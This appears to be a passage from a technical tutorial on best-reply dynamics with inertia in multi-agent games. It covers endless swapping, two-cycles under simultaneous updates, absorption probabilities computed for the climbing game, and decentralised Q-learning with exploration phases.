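As both inertias go to zero, the probability of ending on A approaches 1/2. If the inertias are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 at every value between 0 and 1. But when both are zero, the pair never settles, so the probability of ending on either A or B is 0.

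If both agents have inertia λ, the pair takes 1/(2λ(1 − λ)) updates to settle on average, which is 2 at λ = 0.5, about 50 at λ = 0.01 and about 500 at λ = 0.001. The probability that the pair has settled after ten updates is 18% at λ = 0.01 and 2% at λ = 0.001. An engineer who watched ten updates at the lower value would probably see only swapping, even though the pair eventually settles with probability 1. The swapping also stops if only one agent has inertia. If agent 1 always moves and agent 2 has inertia 0.5, the pair settles in two updates on average, and it settles on A in a third of cases.

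Mu, Zeng and colleagues observed endless mismatch between language-model agents, as they report in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). Two agents running on the model Llama 3.3 70B chose between two options for 15 rounds and earned 5 points each whenever their choices differed. This is the convention game with one agent's options renamed. The experimenters started every run with a mismatch and compared two kinds of agent:

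- Two agents that replied to the partner's last choice scored 0 of 75 points in all 30 runs.
- Two agents that expected the partner to switch also scored 0, because both stayed put and waited.
- One agent of each kind scored the full 75 points in every run.

The first pair behaves like agents with inertia 0 and the second like agents with inertia 1. When the agents instead received running counts of the partner's past choices, the first pair averaged about 12 points. Mu and colleagues attribute these occasional successes to randomness in the model's choices once the counts for the two options were about equal.

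Inertia is less effective in a large group, because many independent random choices average out. In *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, Penna and Viennot (2016) consider two groups of equal size in which each agent wants to match the majority of the other group. Suppose every agent has inertia 1/2, two-thirds of the first group follow A, and two-thirds of the second follow B. The agents in each group's majority are dissatisfied, and about half of them switch. About two-thirds of the first group now follow B and two-thirds of the second follow A, so the groups have swapped conventions, much as two agents without inertia would. Penna and Viennot prove that, for any fixed inertia, the expected time to settle from some starting point of this kind grows exponentially with the number of agents.

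The remedy is to make agents with many neighbours more inert. On a network where each agent wants to match most of its neighbours, if every agent moves with a probability somewhat below 1/d, where d is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, the expected time is polynomial. This resembles the inertia of 1 − 1/N that gives the best lower bound on p_min.

### Orders that never settle

The endless swap is one case of a general result. Jaggard and colleagues prove that if every best reply is unique and a game has at least two equilibria, some start and some order of updates keep the agents from ever settling, even though every agent moves infinitely often. The proof has three steps:

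1. Take two joint policies that differ only in one agent's policy, and let that agent move first. Its reply depends only on the others, so both starts lead to the same joint policy. If both are committed, they must be committed to the same equilibrium.
2. Changing one agent's policy at a time leads from any joint policy to any other. If all were committed, they would therefore all be committed to one equilibrium. The game has at least two, so some joint policy is uncommitted.
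3. From an uncommitted joint policy, it is always possible to arrange the updates so that any chosen agent gets a turn and the outcome remains open. Repeating this for each agent in rotation produces an order that never settles.

The order of updates can determine whether agents settle at all. Consider three agents choosing between two technologies, A and B, where each wants to match the majority of the other two and picks A in a tie. AAA and BBB are equilibria. If the agents start at ABB and agents 1 and 2 update together, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 1, the joint policy goes from ABB to BAB to BBA and back to ABB. Repeating this order keeps them in the cycle forever. If one agent, chosen uniformly at random, updates at a time instead, they settle at BBB when agent 1 updates first and at AAA otherwise, so they settle on A with probability 2/3.

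In team games and potential games, where taking turns always works, any order that fails must have several agents moving at once.

### Why simultaneous replies produce two-cycles

When two agents always reply simultaneously, their moves separate into two sequences that never affect each other. In one sequence, agent 1 replies at update 1 to agent 2's starting choice, agent 2 replies to that move at update 2, agent 1 replies to agent 2's new move at update 3, and so on. The same sequence would result if the agents took turns and agent 1 moved first. The remaining moves form the sequence that would result if agent 2 moved first.

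In a potential game, each sequence ends at an equilibrium. If both sequences end at the same equilibrium, the agents settle there. If they end at different ones, the agents alternate between two joint policies, each combining one agent's policy from the first equilibrium with the other agent's policy from the second. In the game at the start of this section, simultaneous replies from (T, C) alternate between (T, C) and (B, L). The rewards in this cycle are 5 and 1, although either agent could reach an equilibrium, worth 9 or 8, by moving alone. Simultaneous updating settles from exactly the five starting points where the outcome doesn't depend on which agent moves first.

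Once two agents are in such a two-cycle, they are effectively playing the convention game. From (T, C), they reach (B, C) if only agent 1 moves and (T, L) if only agent 2 moves. If agents 1 and 2 acquired inertias of 0.25 and 0.75 at that point, they would end at (T, L) with probability 0.25, by the earlier formula.

A similar pattern holds for any number of agents on certain networks. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) recounts a proof by Goles and Olivos that simultaneous updating on a finite network ends in a fixed point or a cycle of period two. The proof requires that influence is symmetric and that each agent switches at a threshold of support among its neighbours. Agents who follow the majority of their neighbours meet the threshold condition, and *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* (2016) notes that following the majority is a best reply in a coordination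 game on the network. It adds that the result extends to agents who follow the minority. On infinite networks, cycles of any length can occur.

### Two-cycles in large random games

*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) shows that the two sequences almost never reach the same equilibrium in large two-agent games. In small games, they may well do so. In the paper's model, the game has a single state and each agent has m actions. Each joint action gets an independent random value from a continuous distribution, which rules out ties, and both agents receive that value as their reward.

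Their theorem concerns simultaneous best replies without inertia. For any ε between 0 and 1, if m is large enough, the pair enters a two-cycle within

log(ε)/log(3/4)

updates with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05 this is about 10 updates. The number of updates does not grow with m, so the agents try only a tiny fraction of the joint actions before they get stuck.

The proof goes as follows:

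1. Each of the two sequences ends at an equilibrium, as in any potential game, so the pair ends at an equilibrium or in a two-cycle.
2. Rewards that the agents have already compared are no longer fresh random draws, which complicates the probabilities. The proof therefore introduces a simpler process, in which an agent may choose only an action it has never played or the one it played two updates ago. This process always ends in a two-cycle.
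3. In the simpler process, the chance that at least one sequence stops is at least 1/2 at each update. Once one has stopped, the other stops with probability at least 1/2 at each update. From this the proof concludes that the process is still going after T updates with probability at most (3/4)^T.
4. For any fixed number of updates, the probability that the real process departs from the simpler one goes to zero as m grows.

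The detailed proof splits ε into three parts and so needs log(ε/3)/log(3/4) updates, or about 14 for ε = 0.05. Both figures are higher than necessary. When m is large, an agent's current reward is the best of about m draws at the first comparison, 2m at the second and 3m at the third, and each time it is compared with about m new draws. The sequence therefore stops with probability about 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. The probability that it continues past four comparisons is about 1/120, so both sequences have usually stopped within five updates.

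Runs with different starting points or update orders usually stop at different equilibria because there are so many. With 50 actions per agent, a random game in which the agents receive identical rewards has about 25 equilibria on average, according to a formula in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026).

The condition that m be "large enough" is strict. The proof shows that, over ten updates, the chance that a given agent returns to an action it played more than two updates earlier is at most 36/(m − 1). This bound is about 7% for 500 actions but 73% for 50, which is too high to give a useful guarantee.

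Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues simulated 10,000 two-agent games with 50 actions and 1,000 with 500 actions. They varied the correlation between the agents' rewards, where 1 means identical rewards. At least 90% of runs ended in a two-cycle once the correlation reached 0.9 with 50 actions, or 0.75 with 500. Two-cycles therefore do not require the agents to have identical rewards.

### Three or more agents

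With three agents the two-sequence argument breaks down. Each agent now replies to a pair of choices, and the others can change both at the same update. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues simulated these games, again with everyone moving at every update:

| Agents | Actions per agent | Games | Joint actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 1,000 | 6,250,000 |

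In all three settings, the agents reached an equilibrium with probability close to 1 when their rewards were highly correlated. With three agents and 50 actions, they reached it in fewer than 100 updates when the correlation was 0.9 or higher.

A rough calculation suggests why agents with identical rewards tend to reach an equilibrium before they enter a cycle. With three agents and 50 actions each, a joint action is an equilibrium if its reward beats 147 alternatives (49 for each agent), which has probability 1/148. If each update produced a new random joint action, the group would need about 150 updates to reach an equilibrium but about 440 to repeat a joint action and enter a cycle. More actions widen this gap. The calculation is only a plausible explanation, because the real process does not pick joint actions at random and it settled faster than this estimate.

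Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also compared simultaneous best replies with softmax policy gradient, a standard method in which agents gradually shift probability towards better actions. In three-agent games with 50 actions, best replies converged in roughly a thousandth of the time but reached equilibria with slightly lower rewards. The comparison favours best replies, because each agent must know its own rewards and see the others' actions to find its best reply.

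No one has proved that simultaneous best replies usually settle in random potential games with three or more agents. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues conjecture that they do, but did not simulate games with more than four agents. Even a proof would cover only typical games. In the three-agent technology game, for example, the group can cycle forever when everyone moves at once if agents break ties by copying their left-hand neighbour instead of choosing A.

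## How is the probability of each outcome calculated exactly?

The two-convention game needed only one equation because its two transient joint policies mirror each other. For games without such symmetry, Altabaa and colleagues solve the equations for all transient joint policies at once. Their Proposition 5.1 gives a matrix formula for the probability of ending at each equilibrium, for any finite number of agents and policies.

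The climbing game is a convenient example. It comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents form a team, the game has a single state, and both agents receive the reward in the cell where the first agent's row meets the second agent's column:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
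| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The equilibria are (a, a), worth 11, and (b, b), worth 7. The cell (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because the first agent can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b. *QSIM* (2026), which tests a learning algorithm on a relabelled version of the game, nevertheless lists the cell worth 5 as a local optimum.

The calculation needs only the agents' best replies:

| If the other agent plays | a | b | c |
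|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's best reply | a | b | b |
| Second agent's best reply | a | b | c |

### The probabilities for one update

Altabaa and colleagues analyse a general rule in which satisfied agents keep their policies and each dissatisfied agent draws its next policy from a probability distribution ψ, which may depend on the agent's set of best replies.

Updating with inertia fits this rule if ψ may also depend on the agent's present policy. In that case, ψ puts probability λ on the present policy and divides the remaining 1 − λ equally among the best replies. Under the rule, ψ can also put some probability on policies that are not best replies.

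Let pᵢ(π, γ) be the probability that agent i has policy γ after an update that starts from the joint policy π. For a satisfied agent, this is 1 if γ is its present policy and 0 otherwise. For a dissatisfied agent, it is the probability that ψ gives to γ. The agents draw independently, so their probabilities multiply:

**P(π, π′) = p₁(π, π′₁) × p₂(π, π′₂) × … × p_N(π, π′_N),**

where π′ᵢ is agent i's policy in the new joint policy π′.

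Suppose both agents in the climbing game have inertia 1/2 and are at (a, c). The first agent's best reply is b and the second's is a, so both are dissatisfied. They move to (b, c), (a, a) or (b, a), or stay at (a, c), each with probability 1/4. At (c, c) the second agent is satisfied and contributes a factor of 1. The pair therefore moves to (b, c) with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays.

If agents take turns in a random order, their moves are not independent, so the product formula does not apply. The rest of the calculation still works because it depends only on the transition probabilities.

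### Sorting the joint policies

Suppose that t joint policies are transient and the other r are equilibria. If the transient ones come first, the table of transition probabilities has four blocks:

```
                    to transient    to equilibria
from transient           Q                R
from equilibria          0                I
```

Q holds the probabilities of moving from one transient joint policy to another, and R holds the probabilities of moving from a transient joint policy straight to an equilibrium. The bottom row shows that the process never leaves an equilibrium. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

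The climbing game has seven transient joint policies and two equilibria. In the table below, ab means that the first agent plays a and the second plays b. Both agents have inertia 1/2. The first seven columns of numbers form Q, and the last two form R.

| From | ab | ba | ac | ca | bc | cb | cc | **aa** | **bb** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1/4** | **1/4** |
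| ba | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1/4** | **1/4** |
| ac | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | **1/4** | **0** |
| ca | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | **1/4** | **0** |
| bc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **1/2** |
| cb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | **0** | **1/4** |
| cc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | **0** | **0** |

### From one update to the final outcome

Entry B(i, j) of the absorption matrix B is the probability that the process ends at equilibrium j if it starts from transient joint policy i. There are two standard ways to find B.

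Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, consider what the first update can do. It may take the process straight to j, with probability R(i, j). It may instead lead to some transient joint policy k, from which the process still has probability B(k, j) of ending at j. If it leads to a different equilibrium, the process can never reach j. Adding up the cases gives

B(i, j) = R(i, j) + Σₖ Q(i, k) B(k, j).

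Written for all starts and equilibria together, this is B = R + QB. Moving QB to the left gives (I − Q)B = R, and so

**B = (I − Q)⁻¹R.**

The last step requires I − Q to have an inverse. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that it does whenever the process can reach an equilibrium from every start. If (I − Q)x = 0 for some vector x, then x = Qx, and applying this repeatedly gives x = Qⁿx for every n. The entries of Qⁿ are the probabilities of being at each transient joint policy after n updates, and these go to zero because the process is certain to settle. So x must be zero, and a square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero has an inverse.

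The second derivation adds up the possible times of arrival. To reach an equilibrium at update n + 1, the process must still be at a transient joint policy after n updates and then make the final move. These probabilities are the entries of QⁿR, so

B = R + QR + Q²R + … = (I + Q + Q² + …)R.

The two answers agree because multiplying I + Q + … + Qⁿ by I − Q gives I − Qⁿ⁺¹, which approaches I as n grows. The infinite sum is therefore (I − Q)⁻¹, which Kemeny and Snell call the fundamental matrix, N. If the process starts at i, N(i, k) is the average number of times it is at k before it settles, counting the start if i and k are the same.

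For example, a pair that starts the climbing game at ac is there 4/3 times on average. It is at ba 1/2 times, at ab 1/6 times and at bc 2/3 times, and it is never at the other three transient joint policies. Each time it is at ac, ba or ab, it has a 1/4 chance of moving directly to aa. It cannot do so from bc. The probability of ending at aa is therefore

(4/3 + 1/2 + 1/6) × 1/4 = 1/2.

If the start is also random, let A₀ be a row of numbers that gives the probability of starting at each joint policy, with the transient ones first. The full result of Altabaa and colleagues is then

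```
                                    [ 0    (I − Q)⁻¹R ]
final probabilities  =  A₀  ×       [                 ]
                                    [ 0         I     ]
```

The zeros on the left mean that the process does not end at a transient joint policy. The bottom row covers runs that start at an equilibrium and stay there. The formula averages the outcome probabilities over the possible starting joint policies.

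A computer can get the probabilities for one equilibrium j without finding the whole inverse, by solving the linear equations (I − Q)x = Rⱼ, where Rⱼ is the column of R for that equilibrium. This requires one equation for each transient joint policy, which is impractical when there are too many to list. In some large games, the equations separate into small groups. The line-walkers have 992 transient joint policies, but two agents who copy each other's lists can only swap them or settle, so the equations split into 496 independent pairs.

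### How long settling takes

Each row of N gives the average number of times the process is at each transient joint policy, so the sum of the row is the average number of updates before it settles. In matrix form,

**expected numbers of updates = (I − Q)⁻¹1,**

where 1 is a column of ones. From ac, the pair takes 4/3 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 8/3 updates on average.

The first-update argument gives the same answer. If T is the column of expected numbers of updates starting from each transient joint policy, then T = 1 + QT, where the 1 is for the first update and QT is the expected number of updates after it.

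The full results for the climbing game, with inertia 1/2 for both agents, are:

| Start | Ends at (a, a) | Ends at (b, b) | Average number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| ba | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| ac | 1/2 | 1/2 | 8/3 |
| ca | 1/2 | 1/2 | 32/9 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bc | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| cb | 0 | 1 | 10/3 |
| cc | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **All nine equally likely** | **1/3** | **2/3** | **about 2.2** |

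Individual runs vary widely around these averages. Kemeny and Snell give the variance of the number of updates as (2N − I)T − T², where T² is T with each entry squared. From ca, the average is about 3.6 updates and the standard deviation is about 2.3.

We can also use the fundamental matrix to estimate how much the agents lose before they settle. If they collect the reward in their current cell once before each update, their expected total from ac is 4/3 × 0 + (1/2 + 1/6) × (−30) + 2/3 × 6 = −16.

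### Why the better equilibrium gets one third

The total of 1/3 does not depend on the inertias, as long as both are strictly between 0 and 1. This is because a is an agent's best reply only when the other agent is playing a. If neither agent plays a, neither will play it again, and the pair must end at (b, b).

Now suppose that only the first agent plays a, as at ab and ac. Each update has four possible results:

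- If neither agent moves, nothing changes.
- If only the second agent moves, it copies a, and the pair settles at (a, a).
- If only the first agent moves, a disappears from play, and the pair is bound for (b, b).
- If both move, the second agent is now the only one playing a.

These are the same possibilities as in the two-convention game, with "not a" in place of the second convention. The probability of ending at (a, a) from ab or ac is therefore x = (1 − λ₂)/(2 − λ₁ − λ₂), by the formula derived there. From ba or ca, where only the second agent plays a, it is 1 − x. Adding up all nine starts gives

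(1 + 2x + 2(1 − x))/9 = 3/9 = 1/3.

Altabaa and colleagues used inertias of 0.25 and 0.75 in their simulation, which gives x = 1/4. Play then reaches (a, a) with probability 1/4 from ab or ac and 3/4 from ba or ca. The changes cancel when the start is uniform, because each agent is then equally likely to be the only one playing a.

They do not cancel for every starting distribution. If the agents independently start with a with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the same four cases give

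probability of ending at (a, a) = xp₁ + (1 − x)p₂.

If both agents are equally likely to start with action a (p₁ = p₂), they settle on a with that same probability, whatever their inertias. But if the first agent always starts with a and the second chooses uniformly among three actions, the probability that they settle on a is 2/3 when their inertias are equal, and 1/2 when the first agent's inertia is 0.25 and the second's is 0.75.

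This argument treats each group of joint policies as a single state, which is exact when all members of a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players* (2025) uses a similar simplification for interchangeable players who choose among three strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It records only how many players use each strategy, so three players have 10 possible states instead of 27. Under its best-response rule, the only absorbing states are the three in which everybody uses the same strategy. The same matrix formula gives the probability of ending at each of these three from any other state.

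### What happens without inertia

If both agents always move when dissatisfied, each joint policy has only one possible successor:

- aa and bb stay where they are.
- bc goes to bb.
- cb and cc go to bc and then to bb.
- ab and ba alternate forever.
- ac goes to ba, and ca goes to ac and then to ba, so both join the alternation.

From a uniform start, 1/9 of runs end at (a, a), 4/9 end at (b, b), and 4/9 never settle. Any positive inertia would eventually end the alternation and restore the probabilities of 1/3 for (a, a) and 2/3 for (b, b).

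The matrix formula fails in this case if one treats ab and ba as transient, because I − Q then has no inverse. The equations for the probability of ending at (a, a) from these two states both reduce to B(ab) = B(ba), which has infinitely many solutions.

In this form, the formula requires the process to be absorbing, meaning that it can reach an equilibrium from every starting point. Weak acyclicity ensures this when the agents have inertia, but not when they always move, as in the corridor robot example.

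### What the formula ignores

The formula depends only on the best-reply graph, the updating rule and the starting distribution, so the size of the rewards matters only in determining which replies are best. If the reward at (a, a) were a million instead of 11, the agents would still reach it from a uniform start with probability 1/3. Altabaa and colleagues point out that in some team games the probability of reaching the best joint policy can be arbitrarily small.

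The penalty of −30 does not affect the absorption probabilities either. Replacing both penalties with +5 leaves every best reply unchanged, so every entry in Q and R stays the same. Yet *QSIM* attributes the difficulty of the climbing game to this penalty. Both can be true because the algorithms tested on the game do not start from a random joint policy with known best replies.

Suppose instead that each agent first tries its actions against a partner who chooses at random, and then starts with the action that has the highest average reward. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates these averages for the climbing game, with the agents' roles swapped:

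| Action | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| a | −19/3 | −19/3 |
| b | −17/3 | −23/3 |
| c | 5/3 | 11/3 |

Both agents would start with c, and from (c, c) the probability of reaching (a, a) is zero. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment followed this route. They first played mostly (c, c), then one agent switched to b, and eventually the other did too. They then stayed at (b, b).

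With +5 in place of the penalties, the first agent's averages would be 16/3, 6 and 5/3, and the second's would be 16/3, 4 and 11/3. The agents would start at (b, a) and, if their inertias were equal, reach (a, a) with probability 1/2. The penalty therefore affects where the agents start, but not their best-reply updating after that.

The absorption probabilities can also change abruptly when a small change in a reward alters a best reply. In the climbing game, the second agent's best reply to b is b, which gives a reward of 7, while c gives 6. Raising the 6 to 6.99 changes none of the probabilities, but raising it to 7.01 makes c the best reply, so (b, c) replaces (b, b) as the second equilibrium. From a uniform start, the probability of ending at (b, b) then drops from 2/3 to 0.

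### Ties

If the 6 becomes exactly 7, b and c are equally good replies for the second agent when the first plays b. Both (b, b) and (b, c) are then equilibria, and the outcome depends on how the second agent chooses between tied replies. With inertia 1/2 and a uniform start, the probabilities are:

| When dissatisfied, the second agent replies to b with | (a, a) | (b, b) | (b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
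| always b | 27/81 | 23/81 | 31/81 |
| b or c, with equal chance | 27/81 | 19/81 | 35/81 |
| always c | 27/81 | 15/81 | 39/81 |

The formula still works when replies tie, as long as ψ specifies the probability of each reply. It also requires satisfied agents to keep their policies. If they could switch between equally good replies, the second agent would move back and forth between (b, b) and (b, c) forever. Neither joint policy would be absorbing, but together they would form a sink set, which the agents would enter with probability 2/3.

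### When some runs end in cycles

The same calculation works when some sink sets have more than one member. Kemeny and Snell point out that what happens inside a sink set has no effect on the probability of entering it. One can therefore pretend that the process stops on arrival:

1. Draw an arrow for every move that has positive probability in one update, including moves by several agents at once, and find the sink sets.
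2. Let Q contain only the joint policies outside the sink sets.
3. Give R one column for each sink set, containing the total probability of moving directly to any of its members.
4. Calculate (I − Q)⁻¹R as before. Its entries are now the probabilities of entering each sink set.

For the climbing game without inertia, the sink sets are {aa}, {bb} and {ab, ba}, and their probabilities from a uniform start are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. If R has a separate column for each member of a sink set, the result also shows where the process enters that set.

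Chance matters more in the earlier game with a reward of 9 for each agent at (T, L) and a matching-pennies loop in the other two rows and columns. When the agents update with inertia, this game has two sink sets, the equilibrium (T, L) and the loop of four cells. In each of the four remaining cells, exactly one agent is playing its equilibrium action. If only the other agent moves, they reach (T, L). If only the agent playing its equilibrium action moves, they enter the loop. If both move, they swap roles. The convention game has the same pattern, so from a uniform start the agents reach the equilibrium with probability 1/3 and enter the loop with probability 2/3, for any inertias strictly between 0 and 1.

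Once inside the loop, the agents keep circling, with one of them dissatisfied at each cell. The average wait at a cell is 1 divided by the dissatisfied agent's probability of moving. In the long run, agents with equal inertias spend a quarter of their time at each cell. With inertias of 0.25 and 0.75, they spend 1/8 of their time at each of the two cells where the first agent is dissatisfied and 3/8 at each of the other two.

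A different updating rule can rule out the loop as an outcome. Altabaa and colleagues observe that the process is absorbing in the widest class of games if ψ gives every policy a positive probability. They suggest that a dissatisfied agent usually switch to a best reply but, with a small probability ε, pick uniformly at random from all its policies.

The expected time under this rule follows from two equations. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that dissatisfied agents have no other inertia. Let u be the expected number of updates from a cell in the loop, and v the expected number from one of the four cells outside it that are not the equilibrium. From the loop, the dissatisfied agent leaves with probability 0.1 × 1/3 = 1/30. From one of the outside cells, the agents reach (T, L) with probability 28/900, enter the loop with probability 58/900, and otherwise remain outside both. Hence

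u = 1 + (29/30)u + (1/30)v,

v = 1 + (58/900)u + (814/900)v.

The solution is about 124 updates for u and 94 for v. The agents now reach (T, L) with probability 1 from every start, although the best-reply graph is unchanged. From the loop, they take about five times as long to get there as agents who always draw from all their actions when dissatisfied, who needed 24 updates on average.

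## Do the calculated probabilities hold when agents learn their best replies from experience?

The absorption formula assumes that agents find their best replies without error, which would require each agent to know the transition probabilities and everyone else's policy. Arslan and Yüksel study agents who see only the current state, their own actions and their own costs, and who may not even know that other agents exist. The calculated probabilities still hold approximately for these agents, but only over a limited number of updates and only if the agents learn for long enough between updates.

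### Learning in phases

Q-learning is a standard way for a single agent to estimate its Q-values from experience. Arslan and Yüksel note that agents can oscillate persistently when several of them use it at once and keep changing their policies. Their algorithm, decentralised Q-learning, therefore lets agents change policy only between exploration phases. In each phase, every agent does the following:

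1. At each step, it follows its current policy with probability 1 − ρ. With the remaining probability ρ, it picks one of its actions at random, all with equal chance.
2. After taking action u in state x, it observes its cost c and the next state y. It then replaces Q(x, u) with (1 − α) × Q(x, u) + α × (c + β × the smallest Q in state y), and leaves its other estimates alone. The step size α shrinks as the agent revisits the same state and action, for example as 1/n at the nth visit.
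3. At the end of the phase, it lists the near-best actions in each state. These are the actions whose estimates lie within a tolerance δ of the smallest one.
4. It applies the best-reply rule with inertia, counting every policy that uses only near-best actions as a best reply.
5. It resets its estimates and begins the next phase.

The tolerance matters when two actions are equally good, because their estimates are almost never exactly equal. Without it, an agent could mistake its optimal policy for an inferior one and leave an equilibrium.

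### What an agent learns during a phase

During a phase, each agent faces a Markov decision process because the other agents keep their policies fixed and experiment with a constant probability. Q-learning converges to the correct values in such a process if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The agent learns a best reply to what the others actually do, however, and that includes their experiments. Too much experimentation can change the best-reply graph. In the climbing game, the second agent's best reply to b is b, but only by a margin of 1. Suppose that the first agent plays b but experiments with probability 0.1. It then plays b with probability 14/15 and each other action with probability 1/30. The second agent's average rewards are

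- for b: 7 × 14/15 − 30 × 1/30 + 0 × 1/30 ≈ 5.53;
- for c: 6 × 14/15 + 0 × 1/30 + 5 × 1/30 ≈ 5.77.

The second agent therefore learns to answer b with c, and (b, c) replaces (b, b) as a resting point. From a uniform start, accurate learners would end at (b, c) with probability 2/3. This happens when the experimentation probability exceeds 3/37, or about 8%. Above 12%, the first agent also prefers to answer c with c, so the resting point moves to (c, c), which is worth only 5.

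### How accurate the estimates must be

An agent can have inaccurate Q-values and still identify its best replies correctly. Let g be the smallest non-zero difference between two exact Q-values of the same agent in the same state, taken over all agents, states and policies of the others. In the climbing game, g is 1. Arslan and Yüksel require the tolerance δ to lie between 0 and g. The agent then finds exactly the right set of best replies if every estimate is off by less than half of δ or half of g − δ, whichever is smaller:

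- Errors of this size can put the estimate for an optimal action less than δ above the smallest estimate, so the agent keeps the action.
- An inferior action is at least g worse than the best one. The errors can hide less than g − δ of this difference, so the action still looks more than δ worse and the agent discards it.

A tolerance of g/2 allows the largest errors, up to g/4. In the climbing game, estimates can therefore differ from the exact values by up to 1/4, including the distortion caused by the other agents' experiments. If agents care only about immediate rewards, this distortion stays below 1/4 for every action only when the experimentation probability is below about 1%. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the best replies do not change until the probability reaches about 8%.

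An agent that knows nothing about the others cannot work out g, so either someone who knows the game must choose a safe tolerance for the agent, or the tolerance will be a guess.

### Reaching an equilibrium

Arslan and Yüksel prove three results for weakly acyclic games. They assume that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other, and that the tolerances and experimentation probabilities are small enough.

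- For any ε, if all phases are long enough, the joint policy is an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every phase from some point on.
- If the phase lengths grow without limit, this probability approaches 1.
- If they grow fast enough, the joint policy settles at one equilibrium for good with probability 1.

In the first case, agents occasionally leave an equilibrium because they misjudge their best replies. Let e be the probability of at least one misjudgement in L phases, where L and p_min have the same meaning as in the convergence proof for the ideal process. An equilibrium survives L phases with probability at least 1 − e. From anywhere else, the agents reach an equilibrium within L phases with probability at least (1 − e) × p_min. Balancing arrivals against departures gives a long-run probability of being at an equilibrium of at least

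(1 − e) × p_min / (e + (1 − e) × p_min).

For e = 0.001, this is 99.8% if p_min is 1/2 but only 50% if p_min is also 0.001. The probability of a learning error must therefore be small compared with the probability of finding an equilibrium. In the third case, the error probabilities shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so only finitely many errors happen.

A second algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel has each agent compare its current policy with one randomly chosen alternative and switch only if the alternative looks better. This lets agents escape some loops of best replies and guarantees convergence in a larger class of games. It also changes which moves are possible, so the outcome probabilities must be calculated from a different transition table.

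Arslan and Yüksel tested the first algorithm on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The state indicates whether both agents cooperated at the previous step, but it is wrong 30% of the time. Each agent has four policies, and two of the 16 joint policies are equilibria. In one, both agents always defect, and in the other, both cooperate only when the state indicates past cooperation.

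The experimenters ran the learners alongside the ideal process, in which agents make no errors, for 1,000 updates starting from each of the 16 joint policies. Inertia was 0.5 and the experimentation probability was 0.1.

| Steps per phase | Learners at an equilibrium | Learners and ideal process at the same joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| 50 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
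| 100 | 92.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 68.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97.1% |

With 1,000 steps per phase, the learners were almost always at an equilibrium, but nearly a third of the time it was not the one the ideal process had reached. Phases long enough for agents to settle at an equilibrium may therefore be too short for them to follow the ideal process. The last column is a rough measure, because one run that settles at the other equilibrium lowers it by about six percentage points. It is also a stricter test than comparing probabilities, since two processes can reach each equilibrium with the same probability and still end at different ones in a given run. The simulation set the tolerance to zero and did not reset the estimates, so it did not quite meet the theorem's conditions.

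### When the outcome probabilities carry over

Altabaa and colleagues address the probabilities in their Proposition 5.2, which assumes that the ideal process is certain to settle. Take any margin ε and any finite number of phases K that is large enough for that ε. If each phase is long enough for that K, then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the learners' transition probabilities over K phases are all within ε of the ideal process's final probabilities.

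The proof deals with two sources of error:

1. The ideal process may not have settled after K updates. This becomes unlikely as K grows, so one first chooses K large enough.
2. The agents may misjudge their best replies in some phase. If they make no such error in any of the K phases, their transition table is the ideal one every time. One therefore makes the phases long enough that an error-free run is very likely.

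A union bound, which adds up the chances of error, shows what the second step requires. If the probability that at least one agent misjudges its best replies is at most 0.001 per phase, the probability of any error in 50 phases is at most 50 × 0.001, or 5%. Each outcome's probability after 50 phases is then within five percentage points of its value for the ideal process after 50 updates. For two corridor robots with equal inertias that start at LR, each convention would have a probability between 45% and 55%. The bound is conservative because some errors are harmless. For example, an agent that misjudges its best replies may still keep its policy through inertia.

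Over 1,000 phases, the same error rate gives a bound of 100%, which is no guarantee. Keeping the bound at 5% would require an error probability of 0.00005 per phase, and hence longer phases, so the required phase length depends on K. K must also be finite because, with any fixed phase length, some small chance of error usually remains in each phase, and errors will eventually occur over an unlimited number of phases.

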